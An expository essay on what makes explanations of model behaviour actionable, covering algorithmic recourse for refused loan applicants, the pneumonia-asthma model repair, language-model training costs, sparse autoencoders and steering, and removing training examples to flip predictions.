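# What makes an explanation of model behaviour actionable for its developers

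## Two people who act on explanations: the applicant and the developer

An explanation of a model's behaviour is actionable if the person who receives it can use it to decide what to change. If a bank's model refuses someone a loan, that person can pay off a debt and apply again. A developer can change the model's training data, training method or internal workings. Algorithmic recourse is a person's ability to change a model's decision about them through actions open to them. Researchers who study it have treated the applicant's side formally. They estimate how difficult each action is, consider only actions the person can take, and predict the effects with a causal model. A correct explanation can still leave a developer with a hard choice.

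### Asthma and pneumonia

In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project tested machine learning for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A simpler system, which produced readable rules from the same data, had learned that a history of asthma lowered a patient's risk of death. Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used this pattern to decide on admission would send home asthmatic patients who needed intensive care.

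The researchers assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern, and they knew ways to patch it. But they could not see which other patterns like it the networks contained, so they went ahead with logistic regression, a less accurate method with one readable weight per variable.

Two decades later Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, returned to one of the project's datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 variables for each. Their model was an additive one, which computes risk as a sum:

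log(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the predicted probability of death and β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve that turns one variable, such as age, into points of risk, and each fᵢⱼ does the same for a pair of variables. A developer can plot all 56 terms. The model still ranked patients slightly better than random forests, a strong method that can't be read term by term. It scored 0.857 against 0.846, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

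*GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021), which presents software for editing such models, also reports a negative asthma term. Its value was −0.2, which cut the predicted odds of death by about 18%. So the developers could see the faulty term on the screen and knew what had caused the fault.

The developers could also repair the model in several ways. They could delete the asthma term, so that the model treats asthmatic patients as average. They could redraw it above zero, so that asthma raises the risk, although they could not determine from the data how far above. They could take the asthmatic patients out of the data and train again, or keep them and mark them all as having died, which confuses receiving care with dying. Or they could remove the asthma variable before training. This differs from deleting the term afterwards, because the curves of correlated variables shift and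 can take over the pattern. Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, warns that removing such variables from the data does not solve the problem. Better data would solve it, but to collect it, doctors would have to withhold intensive care from some of the people they think need it most.

Developers could not choose among these repairs from the explanation alone, and more detail about the model would not have helped, because the right repair depends on what the model is for. An insurer that wants to predict deaths under the care people actually receive should leave the asthma term alone, as Caruana points out. A hospital deciding on admission needs to know who would die without that care, and a model built from correlations cannot provide that, however readable it is. Accuracy on test patients does not identify the right repair either.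 Those patients received the same care at the same hospitals as the training patients, so the test favors the dangerous model.

*Interpretability, Then What?* (2022) describes how the developers of the editing software later repaired this model with a physician. They set the asthma effect to zero, called the edit conservative because the true risk may well be above average, and asked for further experiments. They also gave a small sample of seven data scientists a model of loan repayment and suggested, among other tasks, raising the score of applicants with very little debt relative to income. All seven saw the same curve, and five thought the low score made sense, since people with hardly any debt may have little practice in repaying it. Two of those five raised it anyway, one because they thought people should not get a lower score for having no debt. A third person left the score unchanged,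 and a fourth wanted to ask finance experts first.

Today's language models have no asthma term for a developer to click on. They have billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and hardly any of them means anything to a doctor on its own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states on the home page of its interpretability research, the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Two leading teams have also scaled back their hopes of a full account. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that their team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving problems directly. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar move at Anthropic towards safety work that brings benefits within 18 months, including the search for root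 causes of unwanted behaviour. Developers of language models therefore work from partial explanations, and most of their repairs take much more work than redrawing a curve.

### How a language model comes about, and what it costs to change one

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. In pretraining, its developers run it on an enormous body of text and adjust its weights step by step to improve its predictions. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually full account of this process for one open model, which has 32 billion weights. Its developers pretrained it on 5.5 trillion tokens from web pages, academic papers, code and other sources, then on a smaller selection rich in mathematics and code, then on long documents.

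The resulting model continues text well but is not yet much of an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developers train it on requests paired with good responses. In preference training, they use pairs of responses to the same prompt, one marked better, and adjust the weights to make the better kind more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores each one (for a mathematics problem, perhaps 1 if the result is right and 0 if not), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Olmo 3's "Think" version went through all three stages in that order. Other developers mix and repeat them differently.

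An interpretability finding is a claim about why a model behaves as it does, based on its internals, its training data or the record of its training. A behaviour can enter at any stage of development, and a developer who believes the finding has to choose what kind of change to make.

Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of the prices. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the whole process took about 56 days and cost $2.75 million, at $2 an hour for each processor (GPU). The costs in the table are calculated by applying that rate to the times they report. The one figure for a smaller model, with 7 billion weights, comes from *GAW-PO* (2026), a study of preference training on about 209,000 pairs.

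| Lever | What the developer changes | Rough price and delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data or architecture | The text, or the design of the network | About 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, some 2 million dollars; later stages must follow again |
| Fine-tuning examples | The model responses it learns to imitate | About 2 days; some 74,000 dollars for four trial runs |
| Preference data | Which response in a pair counts as better | About 18 hours for a set of trial runs; 40 GPU-hours, or 80 dollars, for one run of the 7-billion model |
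| Reward | What earns a high number in reinforcement learning | About 5 days; a 21-day extension on 224 GPUs cost some 226,000 dollars |
| Weight editing | Selected weights, directly | No full retraining |
| Steering | Internal activity while the model runs | No retraining; works at once |
| Prompt | The instructions the model receives with each request | No retraining; works at once |

Olmo 3 is small beside the leading commercial models, so the table's ratios matter more than its absolute amounts. The table also omits the work of deciding what to change and making the new data. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), Olmo 3's developers spent about 4.9 million GPU-hours generating synthetic data for the later stages and filtering prompts. The 56 days of training come to about 1.4 million GPU-hours. The processors were of different types, so the hours are not directly comparable,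 but a new fine-tuning run requires few resources only if the developer already has the right examples.

Developers have an incentive to choose late repairs because they take less time. If a finding traces a behaviour to the pretraining text, the thorough remedy is to clean the text and train the model again, which takes two months. A few thousand preference pairs might suppress the same behaviour by the end of the week, but they might not remove its cause. Developers can't tell from the finding alone how much that should matter.

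### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

Much recent work on the internals of language models uses the idea of a feature. For every token, each layer of a model passes a long list of numbers to the next. A feature is a direction or unit in this activity that responds to a recognisable concept, such as hospitals. A direction is a fixed set of proportions across the list, and the feature is active to the degree that the list follows them. Researchers turned to directions because single units, called neurons, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. Whether neurons are that hard to interpret is now disputed. The forum post *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) reports that the company Goodfire thinks they are easier to interpret than people had assumed. Part of the company's evidence is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations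 raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for feature directions automatically. It is a second, simpler network, which researchers train on recorded activity from the first. In a common version, it takes an activity list x and computes a strength for each feature, f = ReLU(Wx + b), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. From these strengths it rebuilds the list as x̂ = Df + c. Training makes the following quantity small:

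‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first part grows when the rebuilt list is wrong, the second grows when many features are active, and λ sets the balance between them. Each column of D is the direction of one feature. The SAE usually has far more features than x has numbers, but only a few are active at once. Researchers, or another model, then name a feature by reading the passages that activate it most. The name is a hypothesis, and the explanation leaves out whatever the SAE fails to rebuild. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (June 2026) nonetheless describes SAEs as a valuable tool.

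A developer can try to change a model's behaviour by steering it with a feature. While the model runs, the developer replaces the activity x with x + αv, where v is the feature's direction and α is a number the developer chooses. A positive α strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. The weights don't change, so the developer can undo the steering by setting α to zero. However, a feature that responds to a concept does not always control behaviour, so turning down the hospital feature may not stop the model from talking about hospitals. Goel, Kauvar and Turner, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), use a feature's connections to later parts of the network to predict whether it will steer the model.

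### What counts as actionable

People in different jobs want different things from an explanation. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners from 20 companies. The head of AI at a bank told them that staff who deal with clients want explanations that suggest how a declined loan could be accepted. Model builders wanted to find out what was wrong with a model and how to fix it.

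*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) offers a definition that covers developers. Under this definition, work that explains or analyses a model is actionable if it produces insights that guide actions towards goals outside interpretability, such as better performance or safety. An action is a human decision that people would not have made without the insight. This last condition is demanding. The paper cites a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often steered language models better than interpretability methods did, and an insight about a feature does not meet the condition if the developer would have rewritten the prompt anyway.

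They grade actionability along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the action is specified. A remark that a result "could inform safety research" ranks lowest, and exact instructions with implementation details rank highest. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action achieves something outside interpretability, from none, for an untested idea, to systematic measurement. The asthma repair is about as concrete as an action can be, since it only sets one number to zero. Its validation is weak, because its editors judged it by medical knowledge and had no results from patients.

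Orgad and colleagues trace an older use of "actionable" to research on recourse and on how people interact with AI. In that research, an explanation is actionable if it helps a person see what to change to get a different outcome, such as raising their income to get a loan. Orgad and colleagues also want interpretability to lead to better models.

Their two dimensions leave out much of what recourse researchers include. A repair can be concrete and well tested and still take two months of training, or need data that nobody is allowed to collect. The dimensions don't account for these obstacles or rank one tested repair above another. For the applicant, recourse researchers use a cost function, a feasible set and a structural causal model to compare possible changes and rule out infeasible ones. They assume that the applicant changes their own circumstances while the model stays the same.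 A developer changes the model, and with it the answers that everyone else receives, so it is unclear whether the same tools can identify which change the developer should make.

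## The refused loan applicant: cost, feasibility and cause

A lender's model adds an applicant's annual salary to five times their bank balance and approves a loan if the total is at least $225,000. One applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank, which gives a total of $200,000, so the model rejects the application. The example comes from *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) and is simple enough that readers can work out by hand what each method of recourse would advise and where the advice goes wrong.

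### The nearest counterfactual

The applicant would have received the loan with either a balance of $30,000 or a salary of $100,000. These are two counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to differ for the model to decide otherwise. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed giving such explanations to people affected by automated decisions, because a lender can produce them without describing how the model works internally. They wanted the explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a different one next time.

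Any refusal has many counterfactual explanations, so Wachter and colleagues look for the one closest to the applicant's actual situation. They solve:

min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x lists the applicant's actual values, x′ lists the altered ones, f(x′) is the model's score for the altered values, and y′ is the score the applicant needs. The first part is large when f(x′) is far from y′, and d measures how far x′ is from x. In practice, a computer finds the best x′ for a small λ, then raises λ and repeats until the score is close enough to y′. The model stays fixed throughout, although a developer could instead ask which training examples would have to change.

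For the distance, they recommend:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how widely people's values of variable k spread around the median. Dividing each difference by it puts dollars and years on one scale. Minimising a sum of absolute differences also tends to leave most variables unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The choice of distance strongly affects whether a counterfactual is feasible. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, entrance exam score and race, then asked what changes would give each student an average predicted grade. With plain squared distances, some answers were impossible. One student with a grade average of 3.7 would have needed −1.6, and another would have needed 8.4. With the weighted distance, the grade averages stayed the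 same and the exam scores changed by plausible amounts. For the two black students among the five published examples, the nearest counterfactual also changed their race to white.

Nobody can act on an explanation that requires changing their race, but a student could use it to contest the prediction, since it shows that the network's score depended on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged does not show that race had no effect, because it covers only some of the facts the decision depends on.

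### Feasible actions, and proof that none exists

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, concentrated on getting a different decision from a fixed model. Their method looks for the cheapest change to variables that the person can act on:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

The action a lists the change to each variable, and f is +1 for approval and −1 for refusal. The feasible set A(x) contains the actions open to a person with values x. The cost function measures the effort each action involves. It is zero for doing nothing and never decreases as the change gets larger.

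The feasible set excludes any change to immutable variables such as age. Some variables can change in only one direction; a person can gain a doctorate but not lose one. Others, such as the number of credit cards, must be whole numbers, so no applicant is advised to hold half a card.

These limits can leave a person with no way to get approval. For linear models, which add up weighted variables as the lender's model does, Ustun and colleagues use integer programming to find the easiest feasible action that would get the person approved, or to prove that there isn't one. This took less than a tenth of a second per person in their experiments. They point out that a search for the nearest counterfactual can't prove that a person has no options, because it may return a change of race even when a feasible change would also have worked.

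If a linear model uses only variables that people can change freely, and approves at least one person, then everyone has recourse, because a refused person could in principle take on the values of an approved one. A single immutable variable can remove this guarantee. Ustun and colleagues construct a case with yes-or-no variables in which the most accurate possible model approves only people with a yes on every variable, so anyone with a no on an immutable variable can never get approval. Developers therefore have to check for recourse separately from accuracy.

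For such checks, Ustun and colleagues measure cost by the largest shift in any one variable:

cost(a; x) = max over j of |Qⱼ(xⱼ + aⱼ) − Qⱼ(xⱼ)|

Qⱼ(v) is the share of the population whose value of variable j is v or lower. If the minimum cost is 0.25, the person must move at least one variable by 25 percentiles or more.

"Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification" audited several models trained on data from 30,000 credit card customers. The models differed in how strongly training favoured using few variables. Favouring fewer variables barely affected the error rate, but it raised the median cost of recourse from 0.20 to 0.39 and left some people with no recourse. The paper traced this loss of recourse to a variable that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted on a loan. A developer could replace it with a record of recent defaults, which would clear over time if the person stopped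 defaulting.

In another dataset they removed everyone under 35 from the training data, because lenders often lack records on young adults. The median cost of recourse for young adults was 0.66 under the resulting model, compared with 0.14 under a model trained on all ages. A developer would have trouble seeing this difference from the model's weights alone.

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) characterises five types of counterfactual explanation, which fall into necessary reasons and sufficient reasons. Necessary reasons are concise but may not exist, while sufficient reasons always exist but can be very numerous. Both are generally too hard to compute except in restricted settings, such as those with yes-or-no variables. The paper leaves open which methods also meet the requirement of actionability, so the applicant may still be unable to act on an explanation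 that is guaranteed to exist.

### Actions as interventions

Writing x + a assumes that each variable moves alone. In the loan example it doesn't, because people save 30% of their salary:

balance = 0.3 × salary + U

U stands for everything else that affects this applicant's savings. A structural causal model is a set of such equations, each of which computes a variable from its causes. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera treat an action as an intervention in such a model. The intervention do(salary := 85,000) replaces whatever normally determines the salary with a fixed value and leaves the equation for the balance unchanged.

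They predict the result in three steps, which they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl:

1. Abduction: infer the personal term from the applicant's actual values. U = 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Action: set the salary to 85,000.
3. Prediction: compute the variables that depend on it. The balance becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, and the model approves. Each additional dollar of salary adds 2.5 to the total, 1 directly and 1.5 through savings, so a $10,000 raise closes the $25,000 gap.

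| Change | Salary | Balance | Total | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Raise of 25,000, ignoring savings | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 | 2.5 |
| Raise of 25,000, as it would really turn out | 100,000 | 32,500 | 262,500 | 2.5 |
| Raise of 10,000, counting savings | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 | 1 |
| 5,000 more in the bank | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 | about 2 |

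To compare salary with balance, Karimi and colleagues divide each change by the range of that variable in the data. By this measure the last row is the nearest counterfactual, but reaching it has about twice the cost of the $10,000 raise. The raise takes the applicant further from where they started, but its cost is lower because it counts only the change in salary, and the extra savings follow from that change.

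The general problem is:

minimise cost(A; x) subject to h(x_new) ≠ h(x), x_new = F_A(F⁻¹(x)), and A feasible

Here h is the lender's decision, F⁻¹ recovers the personal terms from the applicant's values, and F_A computes the new values using the equations as modified by the action. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual generally produces the situation it describes only if the changed variables affect no others. They also prove that the lowest-cost set of interventions never costs more than an action taken directly from a counterfactual. This follows almost by definition, since the search already includes such actions if they are feasible.

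In this example, advice that ignored cause required the applicant to do more than necessary. In other cases, such advice fails. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) describes a lender that considers income and length of employment. An applicant who raises their income by changing jobs starts again at zero years of employment and may be refused again. An applicant who waits for a raise also gains time in the job, so they need a smaller raise than the explanation suggests.

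Karimi and colleagues also tried their method on German credit data. For a 32-year-old man asking for $1,938, it recommended waiting a year and asking for $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period. The method that ignored cause recommended waiting six years. Across 50 refused people, the advice that ignored cause required on average 39% more effort with one type of model and 65% more with another. The researchers calculated these differences rather than observing them in practice, using a causal graph they assumed and equations they fitted by linear regression.

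A causal model also allows a more realistic feasible set. People can't set their credit score directly, but they can raise it by paying off debt, so the score is changeable but not directly actionable. Race is neither changeable nor actionable, and the same is true of anything that would have to change for race to change. The model must also represent what an action leaves in place. Someone who adds borrowed money to their account can keep saving from their salary, whereas an intervention that fixes the balance at a set value removes the effect of salary on the balance.

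### When nobody knows the equations

The advice to earn $85,000 depends on people saving 0.3 of their salary. Suppose they save only a fifth. The personal term is then $10,000, a salary of $85,000 brings the balance to $27,000, and the total comes to $220,000, so the applicant is refused again despite the raise.

More data would help the lender estimate the savings rate, but *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) proves that no amount or type of data is enough to guarantee recourse in general. The lender must know the true equations unless the changed variables affect no others.

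Their proof compares two causal models. Both have two variables, X₁ and X₂, that are either 0 or 1, and a hidden term U that takes each whole number from 0 to K with equal probability. Both use the same rule for a third variable, X₃, when X₁ and X₂ differ. When X₁ and X₂ are equal, one model sets X₃ to U and the other sets it to K − U. In both cases, X₃ is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to K, so neither a survey nor an experiment can distinguish the models.

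Under the shared rule, a person with X₁ = 1, X₂ = 0 and X₃ = 0 must have U = 0. If X₁ had been 0, X₂ would still have been 0, so the two variables would have been equal, and X₃ would have been 0 in one model and K in the other. If approval depends on a high X₃, changing X₁ to 0 would succeed in one model and fail in the other, and the lender can't find out which model is correct.

What remains possible is advice that will probably work. One of the paper's two methods assumes that each variable is an unknown function of its causes plus normally distributed noise, and averages over the functions that fit the data. It then requires:

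E[h] ≥ 0.5 + γ √Var[h]

E[h] is the expected score after the action and Var[h] is the score's variance, so the safety margin grows as the prediction becomes less certain. The other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates an action's average effect on people who match the applicant in everything the action leaves unchanged.

The researchers tested both methods on simulated loan applications with seven variables, where they knew the true equations. When they fitted straight lines to the data and treated the result as exact, the advice worked for only 19% of people when the lender used a simple linear model. A more flexible single fit raised this to 41%. Averaging over many possible functions gave advice that worked for everyone, at a cost of 18.0 on their scale, compared with 15.8 using the true equations. The method based on similar people worked for 94%, at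 a cost of 23.7. In this test, most of the failures came from treating an estimate as certain, and allowing for the uncertainty added fairly little to the cost.

Both methods still need the correct causal graph, which shows which variables affect which, and assume that no unmeasured cause affects more than one variable. In *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) drop this assumption for variables with a limited number of values. They calculate the lowest and highest expected effects of an action that are compatible with the data. If even the lowest effect takes the applicant over the threshold, the action works on average. The lender still has to use its own knowledge of how people earn and save to supply the graph and specify where unmeasured causes may act.

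### Who decides what an action costs

In the loan example, the raise counted as a smaller change than the additional savings because of a choice about scaling. Dividing each change by the range of its feature makes a $10,000 raise smaller than $5,000 of savings only if the range of salaries among the lender's customers is more than twice the range of their balances. That difference may have nothing to do with how hard either change would be for this applicant.

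Barocas and colleagues imagine two lenders with different training data. One lender's scaling equates a year in a job with $5,000 of income and the other's with $10,000, so the same person could get different advice from each. Percentiles have the same weakness because they also depend on the training data. Ustun and colleagues suggest that an expert could adjust the relative difficulty assigned to changing each variable, but a change that is easy for one person may be very hard for another.

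Barocas and colleagues criticise four assumptions, one of which is that variables can be compared by their spread in the data. Lenders also assume that a change in a variable corresponds to a clear action. "Increase your income" could mean asking for a raise, working longer hours or finding another job, and each would affect the rest of the application differently. A causal model helps here only if it represents those actions. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera left actions that affect several variables at once, such as changing jobs, to later work.

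Advice about a loan can also conflict with parts of a person's life that the lender doesn't see. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance should not stay in the old one just to lengthen their employment record. The lender's cost function leaves out the lost insurance, which the applicant would count as a cost.

Lenders' remaining assumption is that the model is stable, rewards steady progress and has only two outcomes. A model might favour people with two to four years in a job over those with five or more, so an applicant who stays too long can lose what they gained. Loans can be offered at different interest rates, so a lender that explains how to get approved also chooses which rate the advice aims for, and it could choose the one that earns it the most.

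The lender could tailor its advice by collecting information about the applicant's health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade people's privacy to respect their choices. Offering several options is less intrusive. Ustun and colleagues produce a list they call a flipset, in which each entry changes a different combination of variables. Applicants can weigh the entries by costs that only they know. But a longer list reveals more of the model, which lenders may want to keep secret, and with a shorter list, applicants may unknowingly change a variable that isn't on it.

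### Advice that expires when the lender retrains

A raise can take a year, and lenders retrain their models in the meantime. Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, tested how retraining affects earlier advice. They trained a model, generated advice for everyone it refused, and trained the same type of model again on data from a later period, data from another place or a corrected version of the records. Then they counted how many people the new model would still refuse after they had followed the advice. All three kinds of change could invalidate the advice, even when it came from causal methods.

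The cheapest action is especially vulnerable because it takes the applicant only just over the threshold. In the loan example, a salary of $85,000 brings the total to exactly $225,000. If the retrained model requires $230,000, the applicant gets another refusal, although a salary of $87,000 would have been enough. Rawal and colleagues prove that cheaper advice is, on average, more likely to fail. For a linear model whose threshold moves away from applicants by a distance δ, the share of advice that fails is:

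1 − e^(−ρδ)

A larger ρ means that the original advice took applicants less far past the threshold. The proof of the trade-off assumes that retraining moves the threshold by small random amounts and that any additional effort carries people further past it. An applicant who puts more effort into a variable that has little effect on the decision gains no such protection against retraining.

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, look for advice that survives the worst plausible retraining. Their method, ROAR, solves:

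min over x″, max over δ ∈ Δ: ℓ(M_δ(x″), 1) + λ c(x, x″)

Δ is the set of model changes under which the advice should still work, M_δ is the changed model, and ℓ measures how far M_δ is from approving x″. c is the cost, and λ sets its importance. The algorithm alternates between finding the model change that most harms the current advice and improving the advice against that change.

Suppose the lender might lower the weight on the balance from 5 to 4.5. The applicant then needs a salary s that satisfies s + 4.5 × (0.3s + 2,500) ≥ 225,000, which is about $91,000. To be protected against this change, they need a raise of about $16,000 instead of $10,000.

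Upadhyay and colleagues report that 67 to 100% of their advice remained valid on lending and education data, without a substantial increase in cost. They also prove an upper limit on the additional cost, but the limit is weak. One of its terms is D √(½ ln(1/η)), where D is the largest possible distance between two people and η is the probability that the limit fails. At η = 5%, this term alone is about 1.2 times D. The theorem therefore does not rule out advice that would require an applicant to change by as much as the two most dissimilar people differ.

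*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024), which proposes a rival method, found that ROAR gave roughly that kind of advice. ROAR's advice changed at least half of the variables, and its distance was up to 30 times that of the rival's. With a neural network, ROAR's average distance could exceed the distance between the two most distant people in the dataset. The comparison is not entirely fair to ROAR, because the rival method is designed for a different problem, people who carry out advice imprecisely, but few applicants could follow the advice ROAR gave.

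Some of the excess may come from the search rather than from robustness itself, because ROAR's algorithm does not always find the least demanding robust advice. *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* (2025) keeps the same framework and finds provably optimal advice for generalised linear models, which include logistic regression. A lender using these models can therefore measure how much extra effort robustness itself requires of applicants. The guarantee does not extend to neural networks.

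A legal remedy would avoid the additional effort. Barocas and colleagues report a proposal by Wachter and colleagues that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise. If the applicant made the recommended changes, the lender would have to grant the loan, even if the model had since changed. The lender would bear the risk of retraining its model, and might have to lend to people whom the newer model rates as likely to default.

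### Approval without better prospects

The applicant could also borrow $5,000 from family, apply for the loan, and return the money once the lender has approved it. Their balance would reach $30,000 and the model would approve the application, but they would be no more able to repay the loan. This is gaming, because it changes the model's prediction without changing the outcome the model is supposed to predict. An action that changes both is called improvement.

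Recourse, as Ustun and colleagues formulate it, requires only that an action change the lender's decision, whether or not it also changes whether the applicant repays. They acknowledge that this can harm both the lender and the applicant if the applicant gets the loan and then defaults. Both gain if the advice also makes the applicant more likely to repay. They suggest listing all the actions that would change the decision and keeping those that are likely to change the true outcome. The lender could estimate each action's effect on repayment as researchers estimate the effect of a medical treatment.

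Improvement-focused recourse makes the true outcome the goal. In the notation of interventions, it becomes:

minimise cost(a; x) subject to P(Y = 1 | do(a), x) ≥ t

Y is 1 if the applicant would repay, and t is the probability of repayment that the lender requires. A raise may pass this test, but borrowing from family fails unless it makes repayment more likely.

Meeting this condition requires more knowledge than meeting the earlier ones. The equation for savings predicts how a raise affects the applicant's balance, but the lender now needs an equation for repayment too. Its loan model can't serve as that equation, because a good predictor may rely on variables that don't cause repayment, just as the pneumonia models relied on asthma. Lenders also lack repayment data on the refused applicants the advice is for, because they observe repayment only from people they lent to.

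An applicant who becomes a better risk is not guaranteed approval either, because the lender's model might not measure what improved. The lender would then have to add a variable to the model or approve the loan in some other way.

A lender without a full causal model can still estimate how strongly its model rewards gaming. Ustun and colleagues propose computing the cost of recourse twice, first allowing changes only to variables that affect creditworthiness, such as income, and then also allowing changes to variables that are easy to manipulate, such as social media presence. If the second cost is much lower, applicants have a strong incentive to game the model.

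Gaming can also make advice expire by forcing the lender to retrain its model. If enough people borrow money to raise their balance on the day they apply, a high balance no longer predicts repayment. After the model is retrained, the advice may no longer work for people who followed it honestly. Lenders can guard against gaming by relying on variables that applicants can't change, but this takes recourse away from everyone those variables count against.

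### Agency, and what the applicant deserves to know

Given these difficulties, a lender might prefer to give no advice. The main argument against this is that an applicant without recourse stays refused for as long as the model is in use, and has no influence over a decision that affects their livelihood. Ustun and colleagues argue that models should provide recourse wherever equal opportunity laws apply, as in lending and hiring, and in the allocation of social services. They extend the argument to models that predict whether defendants will reoffend. If such a model uses age and criminal record, defendants should be able to change the prediction by clearing their record. Otherwise, age alone would be enough for the model to predict that some of them will reoffend.

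Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano give the philosophical version. As Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera summarise it, recourse supports trust and "temporally extended agency", which is roughly the ability to make plans and carry them out over time. On this view, reliable advice matters for moral as well as practical reasons. If an applicant spends a year earning a raise on the lender's advice and the lender then changes the rule, the lender has undermined the planning that recourse was supposed to make possible.

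Barocas and colleagues object that respect for a person's autonomy can require telling them what counted against them, even if they can't change it. The refusal notices required by US credit law rest on this idea. Lenders must give the principal reasons for a refusal, but they need not explain how to overcome them, and may write only "length of residence" without adding whether it was too long or too short. Such a notice is a poor guide to action.

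Advice that lists only feasible actions can hide why an applicant was refused. Suppose race weighed heavily in a refusal, but the applicant could still get the loan by saving more. If the lender suggests only the easiest feasible action, it will mention savings but not race. The applicant may then conclude that the refusal was their own doing and lose the chance to contest it. Ustun and colleagues agree that feasible actions need not reflect the main reasons for a decision, so a lender that wants to respect its applicants has to give them both the actions and the reasons.

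Ustun and colleagues want regulators to treat recourse as a separate policy goal, for example by requiring an audit of every such model. An audit can identify people who have no feasible way to change the decision. Advice won't help them, however well the lender estimates costs and causes, but a developer can help by changing the model, for example its use of the variable that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted.

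## Which training examples would have to change to flip a prediction

A developer who changes a model faces a problem of the same form as the applicant's, the cheapest feasible action that achieves a result, but with more constraints:

minimise cost(a) over a ∈ F, subject to

E_s[B(T(a, s))] ≤ τ

E_s[Aⱼ(T(0, s))] − E_s[Aⱼ(T(a, s))] ≤ mⱼ for every ability j

Here, a is a change to the data, the reward or the architecture, with 0 meaning no change, and F is the set of changes the developer can make. T(a, s) is the model that training produces after change a with random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. B is how often a model shows the unwanted behaviour, and τ is the highest rate the developer will tolerate. Aⱼ is a model's score on ability j, such as writing code, and mⱼ is the largest drop in that score the developer will accept. E_s is the average over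 seeds.

An applicant can test a change to their application by running the finished model, which takes a fraction of a second, but a developer testing a change to the training data has to train the model again. Comparing ten changes to the pretraining text, with five random seeds each, would take 50 full training runs, or about $137 million if each run cost as much as Olmo 3.

The developer needs separate constraints to limit side effects, and these cover only the abilities they thought to measure. They also need to average results over random seeds, because the same data can produce a model that misbehaves in one training run and behaves well in the next. A single successful run is therefore weak evidence that a change works.

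### Twelve examples and two answers

The problem is easier to study when only one prediction has to change and side effects are unconstrained. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, look for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a model's decision on one input. They allow no other change to the training data and measure the size of a change by the number of examples removed.

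Suppose a predictor sorts cases into groups. A new case falls into a group with 12 training examples, 7 of them positive. The predictor outputs the share of positives, 7/12 or about 0.58, and decides "yes" if the share is at least one half.

The positives lead the negatives by two. Removing a positive example reduces the lead by one, so removing two produces a tie, which still counts as "yes", and removing a third flips the decision. Relabelling a positive example as negative reduces the lead by two, because one side loses an example and the other gains it. The smallest change is therefore two examples if the developer may change labels and three otherwise. A developer who knows that the labels are correct has no good reason to change them.

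The smallest set is not unique either. Removing any three of the seven positives flips the prediction, so there are 35 smallest removal sets, and there are 21 smallest relabelling sets. Whichever set the developer picks, the decision also flips for every other case in the group.

### Estimating a removal without retraining

Most models don't sort their training examples into groups that a developer can count, and there are too many possible sets of examples to try them all. One dataset that Yang and colleagues use has 6,920 movie reviews, and a developer could remove three of them in about 55 billion ways. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) use a technique from statistics to estimate a removal's effect without retraining the model.

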